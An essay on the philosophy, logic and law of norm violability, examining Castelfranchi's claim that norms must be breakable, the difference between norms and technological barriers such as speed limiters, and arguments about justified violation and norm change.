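# Violability as a design feature of norms: whether breaking a norm can be justified and whether it makes norms change

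## Norms, barriers and the three claims about violability

A norm is a social, legal or moral prescription that sets out what a class of agents ought to do and that those agents recognise as a prescription. It is violable if those agents can break it. Nearly every familiar norm is violable. In *A Cognitive Framing for Norm Change* (2016), the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi asked whether this is really a shortcoming. At first it looks like one, because a rule exists to bring about some conduct and people who can break it sometimes will.

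A town wants nobody to drive faster than 50 kilometres an hour on a certain street. It can put up a sign. It can also add a camera that photographs every car above the limit, and fine the owner. Or, if it had the power, it could require every car to have a device that keeps it from exceeding 50 there. With only the sign, a driver who is late for work can do 70 and will usually get away with it. With the camera, she can still do 70, but a fine will follow. With the device, the car stays at 50 even if she presses the pedal harder.

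The sign states a norm. The camera and the fine add enforcement, which means detecting and sanctioning violations while leaving them possible. The device is a barrier, an arrangement that makes the unwanted act impossible instead of forbidding it. A violation is conduct contrary to a norm that applies to the agent, whether or not the agent knows about the norm. So a driver who missed the sign and drives at 60 has violated the limit, as has a driver who saw the sign and ignored it, though the first may deserve less blame.

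### Where enforcement ends and a barrier begins

A very good camera and the device could both bring the number of speeding cars close to zero, but they work differently. In *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, the legal scholar Michael Rich (2013) uses the example of a red light to distinguish telling people that they "shouldn't" do something from making it so that they "can't". A camera at the junction may catch everyone who runs the light, but it is still ordinary deterrence, however effective, because it gives drivers a reason to stop and leaves the stopping to them. A device that senses the red light and applies the brakes acts on the car's movement and bypasses the driver's decision.

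Rich calls arrangements of the second sort impossibility structures, a narrower term than "barrier". The government must impose the arrangement, it must make the crime practically impossible, and it must apply to everybody. A lock on a front door fails the first condition. An ignition interlock stops a car from starting if the driver has been drinking. It fails the last condition when a court orders one for a single convicted drunk driver, but satisfies that condition when the law requires one in every new car. All of these are barriers in the wider sense. Computer scientists use the term "regimentation" for building a system so that the forbidden action is unavailable.

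The line is not perfectly sharp. Some writers hold that impossibility structures are only stronger versions of measures that make crime harder or less rewarding, such as the steering-column lock. Rich replies that those measures are meant to persuade a would-be offender that the crime is a bad idea, whereas an impossibility structure only blocks her. That distinction works for the clear cases, but a steering-column lock seems to do both, since it stops the clumsy thief and discourages the skilled one. A crime that is "practically impossible" is also always still possible for somebody with the right tools.

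Whether something is a norm or a barrier depends on which group one is asking about. In *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, the legal theorists Ződi and Bódig (2025) agree that guidance is normative only as long as non-compliance remains practicable, but they point out that a barrier for one group commonly rests on norms for another. If a statute required the town's device, drivers would face a barrier, but the statute would bind carmakers as a norm, which they could break by leaving the device out. Ződi and Bódig therefore object to calling such technology simply "non-normative", as the legal scholar Roger Brownsword does.

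### What is normal and what is required

"Norm" also has a statistical sense, meaning what is normal. If most cars on the street do 60 where drivers ought to do 50, then 60 is the statistical norm and 50 is still the prescriptive one. The three claims about violability concern prescriptive norms, since departing from an average doesn't violate it.

The two senses influence each other, as Castelfranchi describes in the first version of his paper, printed in *Coordination, Organizations, Institutions and Norms in Multiagent Systems* (Noriega and Sensoy, 2015) for a workshop in Istanbul. A regular practice can come to feel obligatory, and a prescription that people obey produces a regular practice. A prescription that never produces one loses credibility. Still, practice and prescription can differ for a long time. Castelfranchi observes that in parts of Italy people very often drop paper in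 the street or fail to clean up after their dogs, though they know, and even agree, that this is wrong. He describes the norm as still in force but ineffective.

A norm can shape conduct even where hardly anyone obeys or breaks it. Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book on social norms, takes an example from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, a people of starving hunter-gatherers. The Ik had norms of sharing and of returning favours, and worked hard to avoid the situations in which those norms applied. They mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and earn a favour in return, and they hunted alone and in secret to avoid meeting anyone who could claim a share of the meat. An observer who recorded only acts of sharing would have missed the norm.

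### Social, legal and moral norms

The speed limit is a legal norm, part of a formal code and backed by formal sanctions. Social norms, in Bicchieri's usage, are informal. People know and share them, but they need not be written into law, and the penalty for breaking one, if any, ranges from gossip to ostracism. Letting another car merge in heavy traffic is a social norm.

For Bicchieri, moral norms differ from social ones in people's attitude to the rule. People follow a social norm on condition that others do too. A moral norm requires, at least in principle, an unconditional commitment, so the fact that everyone else has started killing is no good reason to join them. Bicchieri admits that such commitments can give way under extreme conditions, and she cites the testimony of concentration camp survivors. Because the difference lies in attitude, the same rule might be a moral norm for one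 driver and a social norm for her neighbour. One act can also fall under several norms at once. Racing past a school at closing time breaks the law, offends the parents at the gate and endangers children to save two minutes.

### Expectations, sanctions and internalisation

Bicchieri explains "on condition that others do so too" in terms of two kinds of belief. Empirical expectations are beliefs about what others do. A driver has them if she thinks that enough other drivers keep to 50. Normative expectations are beliefs about what others think one ought to do. The driver has these if she thinks that enough people believe she should keep to 50, and perhaps that they are ready to penalise her if she does not. On this account, a behavioural rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know the rule and would prefer to follow it provided they had both kinds of expectation. A social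 norm can therefore exist even when few people follow it, since people follow it only when enough of them actually have both.

A normative expectation is a belief about other people's opinions, and it can conflict with one's own. In Bicchieri's example, most women in a community dislike wearing the veil, but all of them wear it because each believes the others think she ought to. Some experimental evidence supports the distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), a 1969 study found that discriminatory behaviour depended mainly on what people believed society wanted of them, and less on what they personally thought right.

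Castelfranchi accepts much of this but has two reservations. He doubts that such definitions fully capture norms like the Italian litter rule, which people keep in mind but routinely break. This doubt seems overstated in Bicchieri's case, since her definition expressly allows for norms that few people follow. His deeper reservation concerns Bicchieri's motto for social norms, "do the right thing, but only if others do so". Castelfranchi replies that the condition is part of a person's decision whether to obey and that the prescription itself doesn't contain it. A speed limit of 50, for example, applies however fast other people are driving.

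A sanction is a penalty, or less often a reward, that others attach to breaking or keeping a norm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some social norms carry no sanctions, people often conform when nobody could catch them, and punishing is a burden that each bystander would rather leave to another. These are difficulties for the view that sanctions turn a rule into a norm, a view close to that of early economic models of conformity. Castelfranchi (2013), in *Cognitivizing "Norms". Norm Internalization and Processing*, argues that the main purpose of sanctions is to inform. A fine costs the driver money, but its more important function is to show her and everyone watching that speeding is wrong. He finds this paradoxical, because people punish one another in order to teach obedience that does not depend on the fear of punishment.

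Internalisation is the process by which a person makes a norm her own, so that she keeps to the 50 limit on an empty road and feels guilty if she does not. The sociologist Talcott Parsons built a theory of social order on it. If he were right, people's conduct should closely match their convictions, and the behaviour of others should make little difference to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the evidence for this match is mixed at best, and that norms sometimes change far faster than the theory allows. On Castelfranchi's more modest account, a duty is a goal that a person takes over from a group or an authority and then weighs against her other goals. She can refuse to do what the duty requires, but refusing does not cancel it, which is why breaking a norm differs from never having been subject to it.

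### Castelfranchi's question and the three claims

*A Cognitive Framing for Norm Change* is mostly about social norms. Castelfranchi sets legal norms aside, though he thinks several of the same mechanisms apply to them. He has in mind a future society where artificial agents live among people and can follow norms or, in the right situation, break them. Most of the paper traces how changes in people's minds and behavior reinforce each other until a norm grows stronger or collapses. In the conclusion, he repeats that norms rest on the possibility of violation because they are meant to guide agents who decide for themselves. He then asks whether violability is "just a not so good but unavoidable feature" or has some advantages.

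His answer is brief. Violation has a bad name, and he grants that it does harm, to order, to authority and to trust. But it can be morally justified, even noble, and it is one of the pressures under which norms change, adapt and evolve. Together with the premise about possibility, that makes three claims:

1. The conceptual claim: a norm that its addressees cannot break is not a norm for them but a barrier.
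2. The moral claim: breaking a norm can be justified, which is to say right or at least permissible.
3. The causal claim: violation is one of the forces by which norms change and adapt.

The three claims are logically separate, though Castelfranchi runs them together in a single paragraph. If the first is true, laws against murder are violable, like all other norms, but it does not follow that anyone may commit murder. A person could accept this conceptual claim and still hold that every violation is wrong. The claim also would not settle what the town should do about its street. If norms are violable by definition, the device is not a norm, but the town might reasonably care only that it slows cars. Conversely, one justified violation would show that one norm can be broken, but not that every norm must be breakable.

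Either of the moral and causal claims can also be true without the other. A driver who speeds along an empty road at night to get a bleeding passenger to hospital may well be justified, but the speed limit stays the same. People who drop litter have no such justification, yet each piece they drop makes more litter slightly more likely, and the norm may eventually disappear. "Adapt" and "evolve" also suggest improvement, but a norm can change for the worse. The three claims therefore need different kinds of support. The conceptual claim needs an analysis of what norms are, the moral claim needs reasons that could outweigh a duty, and the causal claim needs evidence about what happened to norms after people broke them.

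Castelfranchi separates the last two claims in a footnote. In the published version, he writes that his defence of violation should not serve as an excuse for the selfish violator, who acts only for his own private interests. He adds in parentheses that even this person plays a social function beyond his personal motives, "as Adam Smith has explained". The moral claim therefore does not cover the selfish violator, but the causal claim still may. His opposite is the person who breaks a norm because of values she is ready to state and to apply to others. A speed camera would take the same photograph of a driver doing 70 to get home sooner and a driver doing 70 in open protest against a limit she considers unjust. Castelfranchi implies that the two differ in moral standing, but he does not explain whether they also affect the norm differently. Nor does he explain how self-interested rule-breaking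 would serve anyone else, since he appeals only to Smith, whose best-known argument concerns self-interest in trade.

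## The argument that a norm must be possible to break

Castelfranchi gives the conceptual claim only a few lines in the workshop volume that Noriega and Sensoy edited, but there is an argument behind it, and it starts from the way a norm gets people to act. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A norm works by giving a goal to agents who decide on the basis of their own beliefs and goals.
2. An agent who decides in that way can decline a goal that comes from someone else.
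3. Whatever she cannot decline controls her body or her situation, and not her decision.
4. So an arrangement that its addressees cannot break is not a norm for them but a barrier.

In his 2013 article on internalisation, Castelfranchi traces the steps from a norm to an action. A driver who passes the town's sign has to believe that there is a limit and that it applies to her before she has a goal to weigh against others, such as getting to work on time. She slows down only if that goal outweighs the others. The process can fail at any step, since she may miss the sign, think that it is meant for lorries, or care more about work. The device in the car needs none of these steps, and would hold back a driver who had never heard of speed limits.

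Castelfranchi also objects to theories on which norms only remove some of the actions open to people. The device only removes actions, whereas a duty can give someone a new goal, such as pulling over for an ambulance.

The argument has a weak point between its second step and its conclusion. A person can decline a goal just by deciding against it, but must act against a norm to break it. Deciding usually leads to acting, but a driver whose car has the device can decide to do 70, press the accelerator and stay at 50. She has then declined the limit without breaking it. The premises therefore show only that a norm's addressees must be free to decide against it. To conclude that they must also be able to carry out the decision, Castelfranchi needs a further premise: a norm guides conduct only where conduct depends on what the agent decides. This is plausible, since the device fixes the car's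 top speed whatever the driver decides about the limit, but some of the harder cases below cast doubt on it.

### Adoption and adhesion

Castelfranchi also makes a stronger claim, that people who issue a norm want others to follow it from a particular motive. His argument draws on the notion of goal adoption, in which one agent comes to have a goal because she believes another agent has it. She may do so out of altruism, because the two need each other for a shared goal, or as part of an exchange, like Adam Smith's baker, who provides dinner out of regard for his own interest.

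Adhesion is adoption in answer to a request: an agent adopts another person's goal partly because she knows that person wants her to. Someone who grants a favour or carries out an order adheres in this sense, while someone who secretly helps a friend only adopts the friend's goal. With a norm, the request goes to a whole class of people, and the addressee has to see that she belongs to it. Ideally, she complies because she recognises the authority behind the norm or thinks it right to respect norms.

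Castelfranchi gives the example of a pregnant woman on a bus who believes she has a right to a seat. If the man sitting in front of her gets off at his stop, she has a seat, but he has not acknowledged her right. The same is true if he gives up the seat out of pity, or because she threatens him or offers him two dollars. She wants him to stand up because he agrees that the seat is rightly hers. Castelfranchi thinks the motive matters in practice because it determines who owes what to whom. She is in the man's debt if he acts from pity, whereas he wrongs her if he refuses her what is hers by right.

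A barrier cannot produce adhesion, because it works without giving anyone a reason. If the bus had seats that folded up whenever a pregnant woman boarded, she could sit down, but the man would not have acknowledged any reason to give up his seat. But a barrier does not rule out adhesion. A driver whose car cannot go faster than 50 may still keep to 50 because she thinks she should.

The claim about motives is too strong as a general account of norms. A driver who keeps to a speed limit of 50 only because she fears the fine has not broken the limit. Castelfranchi allows for this case by calling such obedience "sub-ideal". People may hope that a norm will be followed for the right motive, but compliance does not depend on it. His argument about violability does not depend on it either, because the driver who fears the fine has still decided to obey.

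### Kant, Korsgaard and Lavin on the possibility of error

Moral philosophers reached a similar idea in a different way. In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, Immanuel Kant calls a perfectly good will, such as God's, a holy will. The moral law also holds for a holy will, but does not oblige it to do anything, because such a will already wants what the law requires. Kant concludes that "ought is here out of place". He adds that an imperative only expresses how the law relates to an imperfect will.

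So Kant agrees with Castelfranchi that imperatives apply only to agents who can break them, but he thinks laws also hold for a holy will, which cannot break them. A holy will therefore has norms if a norm is any standard of right conduct, but not if a norm must be a prescription that tells agents what they ought to do. The holy will also fits badly into Castelfranchi's choice between norms and barriers, because its own character, rather than any barrier, keeps it from doing wrong.

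Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian, goes further than Kant. In *The Error Condition*, the philosopher Jeremy Fix quotes her remark that "there is no normativity if you cannot go wrong". She means this to apply even to a perfectly rational will, because she thinks reason can guide a will only if that will could also resist. Fix calls the general requirement the error condition and pairs it with the better-known principle that "ought" implies "can". The error condition distinguishes norms from descriptions. If a fruit fell faster than the stated law of gravity predicts, the law would have been misstated, but traffic laws can be stated correctly even when a motorist drives on the left in the United States.

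The requirement is especially awkward for Korsgaard, who holds that following the basic principles of practical reason, including Kant's categorical imperative, is part of what makes someone an agent at all. Lindeman, writing in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, reports the standard worry about such views: if a standard comes from what a thing is, nothing of that kind seems able to violate it. Someone who acted immorally would then not be acting. Pauer-Studer (2017) defends one answer in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, which distinguishes constitutive rules, which define an activity, from regulative rules, which govern how people carry it out. Applying this distinction to the categorical imperative leaves room for an agent to violate it and remain an agent.

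Douglas Lavin (2004), in *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error*, questioned the requirement itself. As Fix reports the argument, Lavin separates three things that someone might mean by saying that an agent is subject to a principle only if error is possible:

- On the logical reading, there must be some kind of action that would violate the principle if the agent did it. Whether she is able to do it is irrelevant.
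- On the weak imperatival reading, she must also be able to do it, for whatever reason. It is enough that she might miscalculate.
- On the strong imperatival reading, she must be able to go wrong in a properly practical way, and not merely through a mistake about the facts.

Korsgaard needs the strong reading, but Lavin accepts only the logical one, for two reasons. First, if being an agent consisted partly in the capacity to follow a principle, and equally in the capacity to violate it, then being an agent would no more commit anyone to following the principle than to violating it. Second, it seems possible for a perfectly rational person to develop so good a will that she always acts correctly, and not by luck. She is subject to the principles of reason, since she follows them, yet error is no longer a real possibility for her.

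On the logical reading, the conceptual claim requires very little. A speed limit of 50 rules out driving at 70, and that would be enough to make it a norm, even in a country where no car could reach 51. But Lavin is writing about principles of reason, and his perfect agent's own excellence keeps her from going wrong, whereas a device keeps the driver from speeding. The first kind of inability leaves a principle in force, but that is no reason to think the second does. Castelfranchi could therefore accept the perfect agent and slightly revise his claim to require that nothing other than the addressees' own will prevents them from breaking a norm.

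Fix defends the error condition differently. He thinks Korsgaard's critics and defenders both mistakenly treat going wrong as a further capacity that an agent has. Anyone who can walk can also trip, but tripping is something that can happen to a person who walks, not a second skill. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle likewise treated the ability to spell as a competence and the possibility of misspelling as only a liability. On Fix's version, a principle is a norm for someone's action only if error can happen in that action, and for human beings it always can. Even a perfectly skilled builder of sandcastles may lose one to a freak wave.

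This rescues the error condition, but in a form of little use to Castelfranchi. When a wave flattens a sandcastle, that is a failure, but nobody has violated a norm. Fix expressly sets aside intentional deviation, which is the case that matters most here, since a person who breaks a rule on purpose has not failed by accident. The difficulty that motivates Lavin and Fix also does not arise for most social and legal norms. For example, the capacity to drive does not include the capacity to keep to a speed limit of 50, so a driver who does 70 may be driving very well.

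### What the logicians mean by "violable"

Deontic logic is the formal study of obligation and permission. van Berkel and Lyon (2020), in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, compare ten principles about what "ought" implies, several of which make violability a condition of obligation. STIT abbreviates "seeing to it that". The logic describes a single moment at which several outcomes are still possible and each agent has a choice. A choice narrows the outcomes down but may not settle which of them comes about, because that can also depend on other agents. The symbols are these:

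- φ stands for any statement. Here it will be "the car stays at or below 50".
- ¬φ means "not φ", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then".
- ◇φ means that φ can still come true at this moment.
- [i]φ means that agent i, here the driver, sees to it that φ. She makes a choice that guarantees φ, whatever else happens.
- ⊗ᵢφ means that it ought to be the case for agent i that φ.

Violability, ⊗ᵢφ → ◇¬φ, then means that if the car ought to stay at or below 50, it must be possible for it to exceed 50. Refrainability, ⊗ᵢφ → ◇[i]¬[i]φ, means that if the car ought to stay at or below 50, the driver must be able to ensure that she does not secure that result. The inner [i]φ is her securing the result, and the outer [i] makes the failure to secure it her own choice. Opportunity requires that both the result and its opposite be possible, and Control requires that the driver be able to guarantee either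 one.

Four cars show how the principles differ. The first has no device, only a driver who has seen the sign. The second has a device that never fails. The third has a device that sometimes fails when the driver floors the pedal, though the car always stays under 50 if the driver presses lightly. In the fourth, a remote operator sets the speed at 40 or 70, and the driver cannot change it. "Yes" means that the car meets the condition after the arrow, so the principle allows the driver to be under an obligation.

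| Principle | Formula | No device | Perfect device | Unreliable device | Remote operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | ⊗ᵢφ → ◇[i]φ | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Violability | ⊗ᵢφ → ◇¬φ | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Refrainability | ⊗ᵢφ → ◇[i]¬[i]φ | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Opportunity | ⊗ᵢφ → (◇φ ∧ ◇¬φ) | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Ability and opportunity | ⊗ᵢφ → (◇[i]φ ∧ ◇φ ∧ ◇¬φ) | yes | no | yes | no |
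| Control | ⊗ᵢφ → (◇[i]φ ∧ ◇[i]¬φ) | yes | no | no | no |

Castelfranchi holds that, with the perfect device, the driver has no obligation to stay at or below 50. Every principle that mentions violation implies the same. A principle that requires only ability does not, because any choice the driver makes "guarantees" a result that will happen anyway.

Violability alone is too weak a requirement. The remote-controlled car's driver has no control over its speed, yet her duty to stay under 50 is violable because the car can go faster. Van Berkel and Lyon give the example of a duty to bring about an eclipse of the moon, which anyone could easily violate. They present refrainability as a stronger principle that requires violation to be the agent's own doing, but in their logic it is equivalent to violability. If the car can exceed 50, it does so under some choice open to the driver. That choice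 does not guarantee that the car stays under 50, so by making it she guarantees that she does not guarantee it. Conversely, if she can make a choice that does not guarantee staying under 50, the car can exceed 50. The driver can therefore "refrain" in the formal sense even though the operator controls the speed, but people mean something else by deliberately breaking a rule.

Control has the opposite fault, and van Berkel and Lyon themselves suspect that it is too strong. With the unreliable device, the driver can floor the pedal but cannot make sure that she speeds. If a norm applied only to agents with control, the speed limit would not apply to her, and the duty not to kill would not apply to an assassin who might miss. The combination of ability and opportunity fits Castelfranchi's view best. It requires that the agent have one choice that ensures compliance and another that makes violation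 possible, so that what happens depends at least partly on the agent.

Whether a norm can be broken also depends largely on what φ is. A driver whose car has a perfect speed-limiting device cannot break a rule against exceeding 50, but she can still break a rule against trying to exceed it or against tampering with the device.

### Why standard deontic logic conflicts with violability

In standard deontic logic, something is obligatory if it is true in every ideal outcome. A tautology, such as "the car is moving or it is not", is true in every outcome, including the ideal ones, so the logic makes it obligatory. But under the principle of violability, anything obligatory could fail to be true, which a tautology cannot do. Simply adding the principle to the standard logic therefore produces a contradiction.

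Traditional deontic STIT logic makes everything that is already settled obligatory, not just tautologies, which is the reverse of Castelfranchi's view. It counts as ideal only outcomes that are still available at the moment, so anything already settled is true in all the ideal outcomes and therefore obligatory. The driver with the perfect device ought to stay at or below 50 only because she cannot do otherwise, and in the same sense she ought to see to it that the sun sets.

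Van Berkel and Lyon repair this by adding a second kind of obligation, the deliberative obligation. Agent i has a deliberative obligation that φ when ⊗ᵢφ and ◇¬φ both hold, that is, when φ is obligatory in the old sense and its opposite is possible. This definition excludes tautologies and the limit for the driver with the device. But it also makes the principle that obligations are violable true by definition, and van Berkel and Lyon admit that the solution may look ad hoc. The formal work shows exactly what one accepts in holding that norms are violable, but it gives no independent reason to accept it.

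### Duties that arise after a breach

Some norms apply only once somebody has broken another norm. A driver who has exceeded the limit must pay the fine. Someone who has broken a promise should apologise. Logicians call these contrary-to-duty obligations, and the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 how much trouble they cause. His puzzle concerns a man who ought to go and help his neighbours:

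1. He ought to go.
2. It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

The four sentences are plainly consistent, and none of them follows from the others. If g means "he goes", t means "he tells them" and O means "it ought to be that", the natural translation into standard deontic logic is Og, O(g → t), ¬g → O¬t, and ¬g. The first two formulas imply that he ought to tell them (Ot), and the last two imply that he ought not to (O¬t). Standard deontic logic does not allow both, so an ordinary story becomes a contradiction. Other translations avoid the contradiction but make one of the sentences follow from another.

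The problem arises because duties in the standard logic depend on what happens in ideal outcomes, and in an ideal outcome the man has gone to help. The logic has no good way to represent what he should do if he has not gone. People often need to know what to do after someone breaks a duty, and a large part of law deals with this, including the rules on fines, damages and punishment.

Rules of this sort presuppose that someone can break the norm they are attached to. If the man could not fail to go, the third sentence would never apply. If every car had a perfect device, the town could repeal its scale of fines with no effect. This supports violability for any norm that comes with a remedy or a penalty, but does not quite establish it for all norms, because a prescription might have no such rules attached. Many social norms have no fixed penalty, though people usually have some idea of what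 a person should do after breaking one.

### The paralysed patient and the chess program

The prohibition on striking people seems to apply to everyone, but a completely paralysed patient cannot strike anybody. If a norm binds a person only while he is able to break it, the patient currently has no obligation not to strike people. It would seem odd for a duty to lapse in this way whenever someone goes under a general anaesthetic and return as it wears off.

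The oddity disappears once we distinguish the claim that this agent cannot break the norm now from the claim that nobody ever can. The formulas above concern the first claim, since ◇ covers only what can come true at the present moment. A norm, however, is a standing prescription to a class of agents. The prohibition on striking is a norm because people in general can strike each other. The patient cannot break it at the moment, but he belongs to the class, and the norm can still guide him, for instance by requiring him to give up his plan to hit the surgeon when he recovers.

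By contrast, nobody could break a law against flying by flapping one's arms, and it would guide no one. One could still call it a norm in Lavin's logical sense, since it describes a kind of action and forbids it, though whether to do so is partly a matter of terminology. What matters to Castelfranchi is that the law would have no effect through anyone's decisions.

The rules in a chess program that rejects illegal moves come close to being norms that cannot be broken. A player using a wooden board can move a rook diagonally, and her opponent can object. The program instead returns the rook to its square, so the rule has become a barrier and she no longer has to decide whether to respect it.

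A rule of chess can both define the game and govern what players do with their hands, a distinction Pauer-Studer applies to Kant. The rules are constitutive, so a diagonal rook move doesn't count as a move in chess, which might suggest that the rule was never violable. But at a wooden board the rule also governs conduct, and a cheat who slides a bishop onto the wrong colour while her opponent is looking away has broken it. In the program, the rule still defines the game, but the software controls which moves players can make. Players can still break other norms by secretly consulting a stronger program or letting the clock run down out of spite. As with the town's device, there may also be a norm that applies to the programmers, who were supposed to get the rules right and could have got them wrong.

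### An agent who could not have done otherwise

The case most damaging to the argument comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used examples of this type in 1969 to attack the idea that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. Suppose a neurosurgeon has secretly placed an implant in a driver's brain. If the driver were about to decide to speed, the implant would make her decide to keep to 50 instead. She sees the sign, accepts that it applies to her and keeps to 50 because she thinks she ought to, so the implant is never triggered.

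She could not have broken the limit, but she went through every step Castelfranchi describes between a norm and an action, including adhesion from the motive he considers ideal. She is a clear case of someone following a norm. So it seems a norm can guide an agent who is unable to break it, as long as whatever would have stopped her plays no part in what she does.

One reply is that she still had an alternative, because she could have begun to lean towards speeding, which would have set off the implant. But that is a slight alternative, and it is not a violation. Another reply is that other drivers can still break the limit, so it is still a norm for drivers as a group. This works if only one driver has the implant, but it fails if every driver has one.

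A conscientious driver in a car with the town's device is in much the same position as the woman with the implant, so the example does not depend on science fiction. She drives at 45 because the limit is 50, and the device never activates. Unlike the woman with the implant, she could have decided to speed, but neither of them could have done it. It would be strange to tell her that there is no norm for her to follow when she is following one. This is the same weak point in the original argument. Castelfranchi is right that a norm has to work through people's decisions and that a barrier does not, but both can be in place at once. The norm explains the conscientious driver's speed, while the device explains the speed of her neighbour, who has the pedal on the floor.

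The conceptual claim therefore needs a weaker form. A barrier does not function as a norm, and people are not following a norm when only a barrier keeps them from the act. This weaker claim is true and covers most of what Castelfranchi wants. The stricter claim, that a prescription stops being a norm for people as soon as they become unable to break it, is false or at least unproven.

Blame raises a related problem. Castelfranchi thinks that guilt rests on the belief that the person might not have done what she did. Van Berkel and Lyon likewise connect violability with the principle of alternate possibilities, on which an agent is culpable only if she could have done otherwise. Frankfurt's examples challenge this principle, so it is a risky foundation for the claim that norms must be violable. *Ethics and the Possibility of Failure* (2009), a doctoral dissertation from the University of Michigan,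 accepts that a moral theory must leave room for failure but denies that alternate possibilities can justify this. It appeals instead to what P. F. Strawson called the reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude, which people feel towards those they hold responsible. That seems a better foundation, because people resent a driver who races past a school, and they would have nothing to resent under a morality that nobody could fail.

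### Being able to break a norm and having a reason to

None of these arguments favours breaking a norm. They concern only whether breaking it must be possible, and it can be possible even if nobody ever does it. If every driver in the town kept to 50 for a century because each thought it right, the limit would still be violable and would be working perfectly. Similarly, a promise means something because the person who made it could break it, but breaking it does not make it more valuable.

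Violability also lets anyone break a norm, whatever their motive. Castelfranchi's examples of people who knowingly violate norms include a young man who keeps his seat in a waiting room while old people stand, and Gandhi, who, in front of the Johannesburg police, tore up a document that Indians had to carry. The young man doesn't care what the others think of him, while Gandhi wanted to abolish an unjust rule. Both acts were possible because the norms were violable, so violability cannot make one act better than the other.

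Castelfranchi's account of norms, taken by itself, even favours obedience. He compares the ideal subject of a norm to a child who brushes his teeth because his mother wants him to, without understanding about decay. People teach norms, he says, by teaching one another to comply without asking what the norm is for. On this account, violability could well be an unwanted consequence of relying on agents who decide for themselves, just as the risk of tripping comes with being able to walk. There may be other objections to replacing a law with a machine, but they have to identify something that people would lose, and the definition of a norm does not identify such a loss.

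## What is lost when breaking a rule becomes impossible

If the town fitted its device to every car, nobody could drive through at 70. Several legal scholars think the town would lose something by stopping speeding this way, even if few people missed the speeding. People may deserve no credit for keeping a rule they cannot break. A barrier enforces a badly drawn rule as strictly as a good one. It also stops people from breaking a good rule in the unusual case where the rule gives the wrong answer. And it may keep the law from changing when it should. Each of these four arguments holds for some rules and fails for others.

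In *The right to break the law?* (2023), Bart Custers distinguishes two kinds of technology that reduce violations. Surveillance detects them. In many countries, when a speed camera catches a driver, a system prints and posts the fine with almost no human help. Technoregulation builds the rule into the equipment, as when software keeps drones from flying near an airport. Technoregulation also appears in private contracts. A customer can strike out an unfair clause in a paper contract before she signs it, but she can't do so on a website that gives her only a box to tick.

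Only technoregulation can create a barrier to breaking a rule, and a protester who wants to be caught can still break one under surveillance. Custers does not always keep to this distinction. He once calls a speed camera technoregulation, and he says that a speed bump makes speeding physically impossible. The legal philosopher Klaus Günther (2026), in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, notes that a driver can take the bump at speed if she accepts the damage to her car.

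### Credit for doing right

Roger Brownsword uses the term "technological management" for designing products and places to make unwanted actions impossible. He argues that a community with moral aspirations wants its members to do the right thing for the right reason, and that they need occasions to do so. If every car in town has a speed limiter, a driver pressing the accelerator to the floor and a driver who cares about children both pass the school at 50.

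John Stuart Mill made a related point about character in the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). He held that people exercise their judgement and moral preference only when they make a choice, and that "the mental and moral, like the muscular powers, are improved only by being used". He imagined machines in human form that could build houses, try court cases and say prayers, and thought that replacing men and women with them would be a considerable loss. Günther applies the idea to law, arguing that people who only carry out instructions, or whose cars carry them out, might lose the ability to judge a situation and, with it, the ability to criticise the rules.

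Rich adds that offenders and onlookers learn from punishment what a society considers wrong, so a barrier that prevents every offence also removes this way of learning. But he says a barrier can also have the opposite effect, because when nobody does a thing, people may come to see it as something one doesn't do and put pressure on the few who still try.

The argument from credit is weaker than it seems. A conscientious driver who does 45 because the limit is 50 deserves as much credit with the device in her car as without it, although the device makes her merit harder to see and spares her some temptation. A person can even earn credit by choosing a barrier. Günther recalls Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. Someone who orders an alcohol lock for her own car shows similar foresight. Günther also warns that judgement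 could decline, but gives no evidence that it has. Drivers who cannot speed still have to use judgement in other situations, such as deciding whether to let another car merge.

Above all, giving people the opportunity to earn this credit puts others at risk. A pedestrian whose leg was broken by a speeding driver would not accept that the town had left speeding possible to give drivers a chance to show restraint. The argument is therefore strongest for rules that matter largely because of people's motives for following them, such as rules about thanking people, keeping a friend's secret or giving up a seat on the bus. It also has some force against a society that puts barriers everywhere, because people there would have little practice in deciding anything, but very little against a single barrier that prevents injuries.

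### Rules that are badly drawn

Legislators write rules in general terms and cannot foresee every case. Rich gives the example of a city that sets a speed limit because most accidents on a road involve cars above that speed. Some drivers could safely go faster, and the limit already slows some of them for no benefit, but a device that made speeding impossible would slow all of them.

Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, argue that legislators wrote many laws assuming that enforcement would take time and money and that officials would therefore be lenient. In an earlier experiment, they had found that an automated system could issue a typical driver more than 500 tickets during a one-hour trip. The police had at most two cars on that route on any given day, and often none. Legislators did not intend drivers to be fined that often. If people tolerate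 such a law because it is rarely enforced against them, perfect enforcement in effect replaces it with a much harsher one.

The obvious reply is that legislators should correct the rule. Leaving it in place and hoping that people will ignore it favours bold drivers over obedient ones, and may delay the correction. Bruce Schneier's *The Value of Breaking the Law* (2013) praises the ability to break laws. One reader replied that many American speed limits stay absurdly low because enforcement is lax, and that voters would soon demand better limits if drivers got a ticket every time they sped.

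Another reply is to use artificial intelligence to make the rule so precise that it needs no leniency. Günther discusses the "micro-directive", an idea from the legal scholars Casey and Niblett. The legislature would set only the goal, such as safe and smooth traffic, and software would calculate what each person must do to serve it. A driver with twelve years of experience might get a limit of 51.2 miles per hour on a rainy Tuesday at 3:27 in the afternoon. The limit could be different a minute later, or for the driver behind her. A control unit in the car could then apply her limit without any action on her part.

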